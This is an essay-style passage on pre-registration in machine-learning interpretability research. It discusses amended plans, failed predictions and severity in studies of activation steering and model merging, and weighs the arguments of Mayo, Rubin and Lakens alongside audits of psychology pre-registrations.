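The conclusion written in advance for this outcome was that the whole family of linear directions at this site is "bounded". Fixing the wording before the experiment didn't keep it from being too broad, because two strengths can't establish that much and the bias was still falling at the higher one. The second half-step lowered the bias by 0.047, compared with 0.071 for the first. If the drops kept shrinking at that rate, the bias would level off near 0.17, so this type of direction probably does fall short.

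### A registered rule that the analysis didn't follow

A steering direction that works in one setting may need a different strength in another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agent use, where a model calls tools over several turns. A common approach is to pick one strength and divide the effect in agent use by the effect in chat. Pinto measured the effects at many strengths and found that this ratio depends heavily on the strength chosen. For one kind of steering in Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 10.05 at one strength and 0.84 at another.

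Pinto instead compared the steering strengths at which the effect reaches its halfway point. In that Qwen example, this strength was 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in agent use, so the agent needed less steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in agent use, so the agent needed more. The claim that the shift can go in either direction depends on this one Llama result, because no other model had a clear increase that passed the study's screening.

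The Llama result also depends on a departure from the plan. Pinto planned in two pre-registrations to exclude strengths above a ceiling beyond which the readings become unreliable. The main analysis used every strength and applied the ceiling only afterwards, to decide which results to accept. It gave Llama a shift of 1.01, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.27. The registered rule gives a shift of 1.35, but with an interval from −0.03 to 1.59, which includes zero. Pinto discloses this but leads with the interval that excludes zero.

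The screening rule also excluded a result that would have supported the claim in a second model, OLMo-2-7B. Its shift of 20.4 was the largest positive shift in the study, but the rule excluded it because the model's output had become incoherent at the strengths that determined the figure.

Pinto also registered a forecast for Gemma-3-12B before running the steering experiment on it. The forecast used a measure taken from the models' activations, which had ranked the shifts of four models perfectly, and then those of five. Pinto predicted that Gemma's shift would be positive and, after normalisation, the largest of the six, but it was clearly negative. An arbitrary measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four models perfectly and a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five, so a researcher who tries many measures can easily find one that does so by chance.

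Naboulsi's first amendment left no result that could count against the thesis. Pinto looked for a related fault, analysis code that has no way to output a verdict against the prediction. Pinto searched 299 registered rules and found two, in a study already finished, for which the code could output neither verdict. Pinto wrote the missing code and both predictions held, but by then Pinto had seen the data. An earlier version of the search had reported no problems because it was too permissive.

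Pinto registered an experiment that involved editing the format of the agent's instructions to see whether the format causes the shift. A preliminary check failed in all six cases, so Pinto didn't run the experiment and makes no causal claim about the format.

### A prediction that came out backwards

The most detailed version log comes from a study of merged language models. Developers sometimes train one copy of a model on code and another on safety, for example, and then add both sets of weight changes to the original. The merged model may have both skills or lose them. Researchers often attribute the loss to interference between the changes and try to measure that interference inside the model.

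Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied the most direct such measure, the cross-term

I = h(both) − h(code) − h(safety) + h(original),

where h is the activation at some point in each version of the model. Suppose an activation is 1 in the original, 3 with the code changes and 4 with the safety changes. If the changes simply added up, the merged model would have 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. If it has 7, the cross-term is 1.

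Zhu kept the full text of every version of the plan:

| Version | Change | Results known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2 August 2026 | Hypotheses, measures, pass criteria and decision tree | None from inside the models |
| 1.1 | Fixed the denominator used in measuring what erasing the cross-term does; added numerical checks | None from inside the models |
| 1.2 | Fixed the hardware and the numerical precision | None from inside the models |
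| 1.3 | Fixed the batch size and the order of averaging | None from inside the models |
| 1.4 | Fixed the order of the experiments | None from inside the models |
| 1.5 | Added predictions for the next experiments and a rule for consistent reversals | The first experiment's |
| 1.6 | Added a check on whether low precision had distorted the first experiment | The first experiment's, but not the check's |

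A separate memo of specific predictions followed two pilot runs but came before the main set of 1,296.

The original study had 14 predictions, and Zhu gave each a prior probability beforehand. Seven held, four failed and three were "split", usually because the general claim was right but the predicted range was wrong. Ten of the priors were numbers, from 45% to 70%, and the other four were just "high". One of the ten predictions with numerical priors was split. The priors for the other nine add up to 5.3 expected successes, and five held, which is good calibration, though on only nine cases. Of the four "high" predictions, two held and two were split.

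The reversal concerned prompt format. A companion study had found that wrapping a prompt in a standard instruction template cut the visible interference in the model's output about twentyfold. Zhu predicted with 60% confidence that the layers would also generate less of the cross-term on wrapped prompts, but they generated more in all three training seeds.

Zhu recorded the prediction as failed. The same data could have been cited as support for a new hypothesis, that templates hide interference without removing it, but Zhu registered a separate test of it in version 1.5. The new prediction was that erasing the cross-term would reduce visible interference much more on plain prompts than on wrapped ones. Zhu gave this a 55% probability, and it held in all three seeds, with a reduction about 13 times as large on plain prompts.

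The procedure was sound, but the new test was easy to pass. Visible interference can't fall below zero, and wrapped prompts started with only about a twentieth as much of it as plain prompts, so the prediction was almost bound to succeed if erasure worked on plain prompts at all. Zhu also points out that the measure is a ratio. The template makes the denominator, the total effect of merging on the output, about 13 times as large, while erasure removes a similar absolute amount of interference in both formats.

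The check in version 1.6 casts doubt on one of the four failed predictions. The first experiment had used a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and at higher precision 75–90% of what it had measured as newly generated cross-term turned out to be rounding error. The prediction was that this quantity would be 1.3 to 2.0 times as large for one pair of tasks as for another. The original measurements gave ratios of 1.02 to 1.15, but the more precise ones gave 1.81 to 1.90, inside the predicted range. Zhu left the prediction marked as failed, since it did fail at the precision set in version 1.2 of the plan, but the idea behind it may have been right.

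The study's main conclusion comes from later registered tests. When Zhu merged six sets of changes at 1.5 times their normal strength, the model's score on coding tasks fell from about 0.9 to 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 in the three seeds. If the cross-term causes the drop, erasing it should restore some of the score. Zhu put the chance of recovering at least a quarter of the loss at 35%, and no seed recovered that much. Erasing the cross-term at the last layer tested left all three scores exactly unchanged.

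A reviewer objected that Zhu had erased the cross-term only once, at the end of the prompt, while the model recreates it with every word it writes. Zhu registered another test that erased it at every position. One seed recovered 27% of the loss and the other two got worse. So this kind of interference probably accompanies the collapse without causing it, at least in the merges Zhu tested.

Zhu registered 81 predictions, including follow-ups, and many of them had to hold in all three seeds. A prediction about direction alone would do so by chance one time in eight. But Zhu kept to the frozen thresholds. On a larger model, one ratio had to be below 1.3, and Zhu recorded a failure when it came out at 1.301.

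The paper's account of its own record is inconsistent in two places. It mentions six frozen versions but lists seven, and it says that two sets of data were frozen "months apart", although version 1.0 dates from the same month as the paper. These may be writing errors, but readers depend on the log to know what came first.

### How often predictions failed, and who checked

The number of failed predictions depends on how risky the predictions were. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the one team project among the five, is at the edge of interpretability because it is about whether different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Shi and colleagues proved two theorems about when independently trained networks will agree, and registered tests of them in the two kinds of simple model that the theorems describe. The main predictions held, as they must if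 the theorems are correct, so these tests were useful as a check on the mathematics and the code. In trained networks that don't meet the theorems' assumptions, the results contradicted several of the predictions.

The same project also registered a riskier test. One way to compare two networks is to take a picture, find its ten nearest neighbours in each network, and count how many they share. Other researchers had found that this overlap collapses in larger collections of pictures. Shi and colleagues argue that the collapse comes at least partly from keeping the number at ten. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a collection of 1,000 pictures but the closest 0.1% of 10,000, so the comparison becomes much finer. If they are right, the overlap should stay about the same when the number of neighbours grows with the collection. It stayed close to stable in the registered test, which used networks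 that represent sentences. Shi and colleagues found the same with image networks, but they label that result exploratory.

The other four projects compare as follows:

| Study | Registered outcomes | Changes to the plan | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modgil | One verdict "not supported", two "partially supported" | One amendment, to the scope of a selection rule | No review before the runs; an AI agent checked the manuscript against the results |
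| Zhu | Of the first 14 predictions, 7 held, 4 failed, 3 split | Four versions fixed procedures, two added tests | Reviews of earlier results led to new registered tests |
| Xun | Three early checks failed, the location test passed, both attempts at control failed | One amendment, adding an experiment | Xun recomputed the final verdicts; a language model checked the text against the data |
| Pinto | The Gemma forecast failed in both parts | The main analysis departed from a registered rule | Pinto audited the plans and the code |

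A failure rate across these rows would mean little because the studies count results differently. Zhu's seven successes include a prediction that all the numerical checks would pass, while Modgil combined several tests into each verdict. A high failure rate also doesn't show that a study is reliable. In Bugaud's study, 13 of 15 hypotheses failed the registered thresholds, but an author can produce failures just by setting thresholds too strictly.

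According to the authors' own logs, none of the amendments in the table changed a prediction after its data had arrived. They fixed procedures, narrowed a check or added an experiment. The most serious departure from a plan was Pinto's, which had no amendment.

Outsiders would have to take much of this on trust. Xun's log identifies frozen files by their MD5 hashes, which people can forge. Language models also did much of the work. For Modgil, an AI coding agent drafted the plans, wrote and ran the code, kept the log and wrote most of the forecast probabilities. Modgil approved the hypotheses and rules. The same agent then audited the manuscript, which it hadn't written. Such an audit can catch a miscopied number, but it is less likely to catch the agent's own mistakes in the experiment.

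The authors also chose to register their work and publish the results, so they may be unusually willing to report failures. Without a matched group of unregistered studies, these five cannot show whether registration made the results more accurate. They also cannot show how many registered projects researchers abandoned without publishing. Most of the networks were small or trained specifically for the study, so the findings may not carry over to the largest language models.

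Modgil proposes two harder tests of the dials. The first would fix a single rule in advance and repeat the experiment on at least ten new networks, although even eight successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The second would try the method on a property that has no simple formula, preferably as a registered report.

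## Does a plan that can be amended still add credibility?

Modgil, Zhu and Xun all amended their plans, and Pinto departed from a plan without amending it. Some critics of pre-registration think a plan that researchers may change is hardly more informative than no plan. Defenders of pre-registration reply that changes do little harm if readers can see them, and that some changes improve the test. The two sides also disagree about what a registered plan is for.

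### Telling predictions from explorations

"The Preregistration Revolution" (Nosek et al., 2018), the best-known defence of preregistration, argues that a dated plan lets readers treat the planned tests as predictions and everything else as exploration.

The Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF, treats a registration as a plan that researchers can depart from. Recruiting fewer people than planned is often harmless if the researchers tried hard to reach their target and had not looked at the results, unlike testing repeatedly until something is significant.

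Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, objects that neither statisticians nor philosophers have an agreed formal definition of "confirmatory" and "exploratory". He also cites critics who deny that using the same data twice is always circular. For example, the layer-7 team could use its 80 results to check whether a few extreme values make the t-test unreliable, and then run a suitable test on the same results, because the two steps answer different questions. The labels are clear enough if "confirmatory" refers only to the order of events, but they don't show how much a late change weakened the test. A team might correct a misnumbered layer or replace a disappointing metric after seeing the data, but only replacing the metric should worry readers.

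### Severity

Lakens, the psychologist who listed five reasons for deviating from a plan, offers a defence that can distinguish those two changes. He builds on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of severity, in which a claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A test with a 5% false-positive rate has a severity of at least 95%. Rubin illustrates how selective reporting lowers this with a researcher who registers three tests and reports only the significant one. The chance of at least one false positive across the three tests is about 14%, so the minimum severity falls to about 86%. Readers who have the plan will notice that two tests are missing.

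In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, Lakens argues that a deviation can raise the severity of a test as well as lower it. In later lecture slides, he writes that "deviations trade guaranteed error control against a subjective evaluation of higher validity" (Lakens, 2025). On this view, a plan is useful even when researchers don't follow it, because readers can compare the plan with what the researchers did and decide whether the trade was worthwhile.

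Mayo largely agrees in an August 2026 post, *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*. The logical rationale is that a test's error guarantees no longer hold if researchers search through results and report the best. The social one is that defining severity doesn't ensure that researchers meet the definition, so science needs ways for other people to audit a claim.

She also argues that a hypothesis can pass a severe test on the same data that suggested it. One of her examples is a search of a DNA database for a match with a crime scene sample, where nobody names a suspect beforehand. If the database holds a million people and each has a one in a billion chance of a false match, the chance of any false match is only about 0.1%. Searching 12 layers at the 5% level is much more likely to produce a false positive, because each test has a 5% chance of one when there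 is no effect.

By the same reasoning, some late choices in interpretability are excusable. If the layer-7 team chose its layer after seeing the results, but the standardised effect there was 1.0 on 80 prompts, luck would be a poor explanation. Chance would produce an effect that large in at least one of the 12 layers less than one time in a billion. Readers could still suspect the choice of prompts or a bug in the code, but they wouldn't need a registration to rule out a lucky choice of layer. The date of the choice matters when the effect is near the team's minimum of 0.3.

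Mayo's post also raises a problem for researchers who use Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. Some of them accept the likelihood principle, under which that comparison contains all the evidence the data provide, so it makes no difference whether anyone thought of the hypothesis before seeing the data. A researcher who holds this view can still care about error rates when planning an experiment, but has no obvious reason to discount a claim afterwards because its plan changed.

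### Rubin's objection to adjustable plans

Rubin accepts that a well-specified plan helps readers judge severity in Mayo's sense if the researchers treat the plan as fixed, but he objects to plans they are willing to adjust.

Rubin points out that severity depends on how a procedure would perform over many repetitions with different data. Suppose a researcher registers Student's t-test, which assumes that two groups have equally variable scores, but switches to Welch's t-test, which doesn't, when the scores turn out to be unequally variable. In other repetitions, other surprises would have led to other changes. Nobody can list all the possible changes, so nobody knows the number of tests, k, in the formula for the procedure's error rate, 1 − (1 − α)^k, where α is the error rate of each test. Rubin concludes that the procedure's real error rate is unknown, and that registration therefore doesn't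 help readers judge its severity. This would apply even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researchers would have deviated had something gone wrong.

Rubin argues that calculating the error rate only for the test that the researcher actually ran does not solve the problem, because surprises would also arise when that test was repeated. Forbidding further changes would leave the test invalid for some samples, while allowing them would leave the error rate unknown again.

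The weak step in the argument is the formula with k, which describes a researcher who could claim success from any of k tests. A researcher who uses Welch's test only when the groups have unequal variances runs one test per sample, and so has one chance of a false positive. If each test has a 5% error rate in the samples where it is used, the overall rate is 5%, however many tests are on the list. If Welch's test had an 8% error rate in its samples, and those made up 30% of the total, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 8%, or 5.9%. The overall rate gets much worse only when the choice of test is related to the result it gives.

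That can happen without dishonesty, for instance if a team looks for outliers only when the effect is disappointing. So Rubin is right that readers can't calculate an exact error rate for an adjustable plan. But they can still be better off than readers of a study with no plan. Readers of the layer-7 team's log can see what the team had promised, what it changed, and what it had seen by then, and each of these limits how far the choice could have depended on the result.

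His objection also concerns changes prompted by the sample, and an amendment made before the data exist can't be a response to them. Once the team has restricted its prediction to unseen nouns and frozen the plan, its test on the 80 prompts is as fixed as if the amended plan had been the first version. The team can also register how it will handle foreseeable problems, such as which test it will use if a few prompts have enormous effects, so that these choices are part of the fixed procedure.

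Rubin thinks fixed procedures suit factory quality control better than science, because scientists rarely know enough to foresee what will go wrong. Interpretability researchers are better placed than most scientists to foresee problems, because they can rehearse the whole experiment on pilot prompts, find most of the surprises and amend the plan before running the real test.

### Popper and the other eleven layers

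Rubin has a separate argument about the philosopher Karl Popper, whom defenders of pre-registration often cite. Popper measured the severity of a test as

p(e | h, b) / p(e | b),

where e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. The evidence counts for more if the hypothesis makes it likely and background knowledge alone makes it unlikely. No date appears in the formula. Popper regarded a researcher's private reasons for choosing a hypothesis as irrelevant, and relied on other scientists, with other biases, to criticise the published argument. Rubin infers that even a hypothesis invented after the results can pass a severe test in Popper's sense.

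It is hard to decide how to describe the evidence. Suppose background knowledge suggests that the swap does nothing at any layer, and the hypothesis gives it an 85% chance of a significant effect at layer 9. If the evidence is "layer 9 was significant", Popper's ratio is 0.85/0.05, or 17. If the team tried 12 independent layers and would have reported any success, a critic might describe the evidence as "at least one of 12 layers was significant", which gives a ratio of about 0.91/0.46, or 2.

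Rubin would answer that a claim about layer 9 has its own 5% error rate, and that tests of other layers have no logical bearing on it. He is right about layer 9 considered alone, but readers hear about it only because it passed. If a hundred teams each tested 12 layers with no real effect and reported any that passed, about 46 would publish a false finding. Popper's critics can allow for this only if they know about the other eleven layers, and a registered plan is one way for them to find out.

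### Would better theory make registration unnecessary?

Other critics think registration would contribute little if researchers had precise theories and sound statistics. Aba Szollosi and Chris Donkin argue that a theory flexible enough to fit almost any result is hard to test, and that registering one of its predictions doesn't make the theory less flexible. Berna Devezer and her co-authors add that reusing data is legitimate if the statistics account for it.

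Interpretability offers some support for the first point. If a network adds numbers step by step, swapping an intermediate sum must change its answer by a known amount. Researchers can adjust almost nothing in that prediction, so it hardly matters when they made it. But in the network with two copies of its input, a false explanation could pass the test even if it had been registered.

Most claims about language models are less precise than the addition example. No existing theory predicts which layer should carry grammatical number, or how large an effect the layer-7 team's swap should have. Until one does, something else has to limit the team's choices. The statistical remedy also needs a reliable count of everything the team tried, and a log written during the work is more trustworthy than memory.

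### Does a prediction count for more than a fit?

Long before anyone registered an experiment, philosophers debated whether a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if somebody built the theory to accommodate it. The theory and the fact are the same in both cases, yet accommodation seems suspicious. In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober connected the question to overfitting, which is fitting the accidents of a particular dataset along with its real patterns.

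For example, suppose a team wants a rule that predicts whether the swap makes "are" more or less likely. It has results for ten prompts and considers 1,000 candidate rules, all of them false. Each rule has an even chance of being right about any one prompt, so its chance of fitting all ten is 1 in 1,024. If the rules are independent, the chance that at least one fits all ten is about 62%, so a perfect fit is weak evidence for a rule. If the team then tests that rule on ten new prompts, ten correct predictions would be strong evidence, because a false rule has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right.

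The order of events matters here because the team had so many candidate rules to choose from. If there had been only one, a perfect fit to the first ten prompts would have been as impressive as a successful prediction. Mayo, for example, worked out what kind of car had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a tail fin that matched the dent. She used the dent both to form the hypothesis and to test it, but the match was still strong evidence because hardly any other kind of car could have made that shape.

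The layer-7 team restricts its prediction to unseen nouns before running the swap on them, so the amended prediction can't have been fitted to those results. Success on the 80 new prompts would therefore count fully as evidence for it. The earlier results on familiar nouns add little support because the prediction was adjusted to fit them.

Suppose instead that the swap fails on the 80 prompts as a whole, but the team notices that it works on animals. If the team then amends the hypothesis to say that the direction carries number only for animals, it has fitted the claim to the data. It could just as easily have noticed that the swap worked on tools, short words or common words. The team can't use the same 80 results to test whether animals are special, but it could use a new set of animal nouns.

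A late change is less worrying when only one correction was possible, as with a misnumbered layer. Zhu's check on numerical precision is an intermediate case. The range was predicted before the data existed, and only the precision changed afterwards, so the new figures support the underlying idea more than they would if the range had been chosen to fit them.

People can also give predictions too much credit, which Rubin calls prophecy bias. If someone chose layer 7 by rolling a 12-sided die and the registered test succeeded, the result would be good evidence of an effect at layer 7, but not of any theory about why the effect was there.

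### How often researchers follow their plans

Defenders of adjustable plans assume that researchers disclose the adjustments. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Comparing dream to reality*, the audit of 27 studies mentioned earlier. It covered articles that had earned a pre-registration badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Two raters compared each article with its plan on six points, including the hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and analysis. They gave the authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague.

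Of the 25 studies that deviated from their plans, only one disclosed every deviation. Undisclosed changes affected the analysis in 13 studies, the exclusion rules in 12 and the sample size in five. Some deviations were trivial. For example, one team disclosed that it had planned to test 80 children but recruited 81 by mistake.

Claesen and colleagues started with 38 plans and excluded 11, seven because they lacked basic detail and four because the raters couldn't tell which document was the final plan. Two plans from one paper had so many versions and partial updates that the raters couldn't work out what the researchers had finally committed to. A log with numbered entries would have kept the amendments from making those plans useless to readers.

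Rubin collects similar figures from other fields. Between 59% and 93% of pre-registered studies in psychology deviated from their plans at least once, depending on the audit, compared with 84% in neuroscience and 87% in trials of exercise for cancer patients. He takes this as evidence that researchers treat their plans as adjustable. The wide range within psychology suggests that the figures also depend on how strictly the auditors counted.

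*Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations, says that registration can still be valuable if researchers document their changes well, but acknowledges that most deviations in psychology go unreported. The argument from severity therefore describes a benefit that registration can give readers but usually hasn't. But the audits don't show that registration made anything worse. Claesen and colleagues had no unregistered studies for comparison, and their audit was exploratory.

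### Fewer positive results

Several groups have compared registered studies with ordinary ones. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 pre-registered studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same years. They also describe two earlier comparisons, by Toth and colleagues and by Schäfer and Schwarz, that had mixed registered reports with other pre-registered studies.

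| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Pre-registration only | No lower than in ordinary studies | – |

The 96% is hard to believe as a record of everything researchers tried, because with 80% power, only 80% of tests would succeed even if every hypothesis were true. With the same power and a 5% false-positive rate, a success rate of 44% would fit a literature in which about 52% of hypotheses are true, since 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 5% is 44%.

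That doesn't prove that registered reports caused the difference, because researchers choose the format and may choose it for effects they already doubt. Registered reports also guarantee publication as well as fixing the plan, so the whole gap could come from null results that would otherwise have stayed unpublished, even if nobody analysed the data differently. Scheel and colleagues offer reduced publication bias and fewer inflated error rates only as a plausible explanation.

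The comparison by van den Akker and colleagues doesn't prove that ordinary pre-registration is useless. Their pre-registered studies more often included a power analysis and typically had larger samples. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have raised the share of positive results and hidden a fall in false positives. Matching studies by topic and year also doesn't ensure that the researchers were equally careful.

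Parapsychology might offer a cleaner comparison because, if telepathy doesn't exist, every positive result is false and there is no need to guess how many hypotheses were true. Parapsychologists used a prototype of registered reports long before mainstream psychologists did. According to Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, those reports contained fewer significant results than traditional articles, although authors chose the format there too.

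In their review *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues describe the evidence for plain pre-registration as mixed and the evidence for registered reports as much clearer. They also cite a study of 15,992 test statistics in which researchers avoided p-hacking only when they had registered a specific analysis plan. This would help explain the mixed evidence, since many registrations are too vague to rule anything out.

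### The price in a fast-moving field

No comparable figures exist for machine learning, so the debate is mostly about drawbacks. In the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, the sceptic worries that registration will become a badge of honour and that supervisors will steer students away from open-ended work. Many projects in language technology begin without a definite hypothesis, only a wish to understand how a model behaves. The advocate answers that exploratory work needn't be registered, but admits to welcoming a shift towards confirmatory work.

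Interpretability depends heavily on exploration. The maze team found its cheese-tracking channels by looking at them, and it would have been a bad rule to delay such work until referees had approved a plan. But the team could have explored freely and registered only the last step, a test of the diagram on new mazes, without involving referees. Researchers in a survey cited by Pick and colleagues believed that registration greatly improved their analysis plans, though it made projects slightly longer and a little more stressful.

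The sceptic also describes two researchers who expect the same training technique to win. Ann finds that a rival technique works better and publishes that result as if she had vaguely expected it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he has three on which his favourite wins. Rules against revising a hypothesis do harm if they push people towards Bob's behaviour. The advocate would let Ann relabel her work as exploratory. An amendable plan would also let her record the failed prediction and register the new one to test on fresh datasets.

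Registering a plan may also make people defend it. The sceptic thinks this could encourage p-hacking, and Rubin worries that it will discourage researchers from switching to a better method. Hofman and colleagues observed one student to whom this happened. The high deviation rates suggest that most researchers don't feel bound by their plans, though there is no way to count the improvements that researchers didn't make because they did feel bound.

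A public plan can also discourage others from trying an idea because it seems already claimed, even though no one has done the work yet. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the registration private until they publish, but then readers can't tell how many predictions they registered.

Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only where a false result would do serious harm. They point out that mistakes in language technology often do little harm and that others correct them quickly. Their exceptions include legal and medical applications, and perhaps the training of very large models. In interpretability, this rule would exempt a first look at verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but it would cover a claim that an explanation of an insider-threat detector is reliable enough for a company to act on. The effort needed to check a result also matters. If anyone can repeat a test on new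 prompts in an afternoon, an independent repeat is probably worth more than a registration. But few people will repeat a test that requires training nine new language models, so readers will have to rely on the original plan.

### When an assistant writes the plan and reviews it

An AI agent did much of the work on Modgil's studies, from drafting the plans to auditing the manuscript. This saves most of the time required, but it also weakens some of the reasons for trusting a plan.

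Writing a plan used to take enough effort that having one suggested somebody had thought about the experiment. An AI assistant can now produce a detailed plan in minutes, with a smallest effect, a power calculation and a verdict for every result, even if nobody understands why those numbers were chosen. It can also produce ten plans with ten different predictions. If all ten predictions are false and independent, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A team that publishes only that one will have a genuine timestamp for it. Unlike a private folder, a registry that lists every plan from a project would reveal the other nine.

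Mayo's social rationale requires that other people can criticise the plan, and a language model reviewing its own plan is a poor substitute for them. An amendment isn't blind if the assistant has pilot results in its context when drafting it, even if its human supervisor never saw those results. The log entry should therefore describe what the assistant had access to as well as what the people knew.

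The team can keep pre-registration from becoming a formality by having one member write down before the run, without the assistant's help, which result would make the team give up its claim. If nobody can do that, the document's detail is no reason to trust it.

Assistants could also make registration more useful. The audit of psychology papers was slow partly because authors changed their terminology between plan and article, and a model could do a first comparison for every paper. Lakens and others have proposed registering code that analyses the data and issues the verdict automatically. This would be difficult for an interview study but easier for an interpretability experiment, which already consists almost entirely of code. The layer-7 team could freeze one script that loads the 80 prompts, runs the swap and prints a row from its verdict table. Before freezing it, somebody should run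 it on invented data for every row to check that it can print each verdict.
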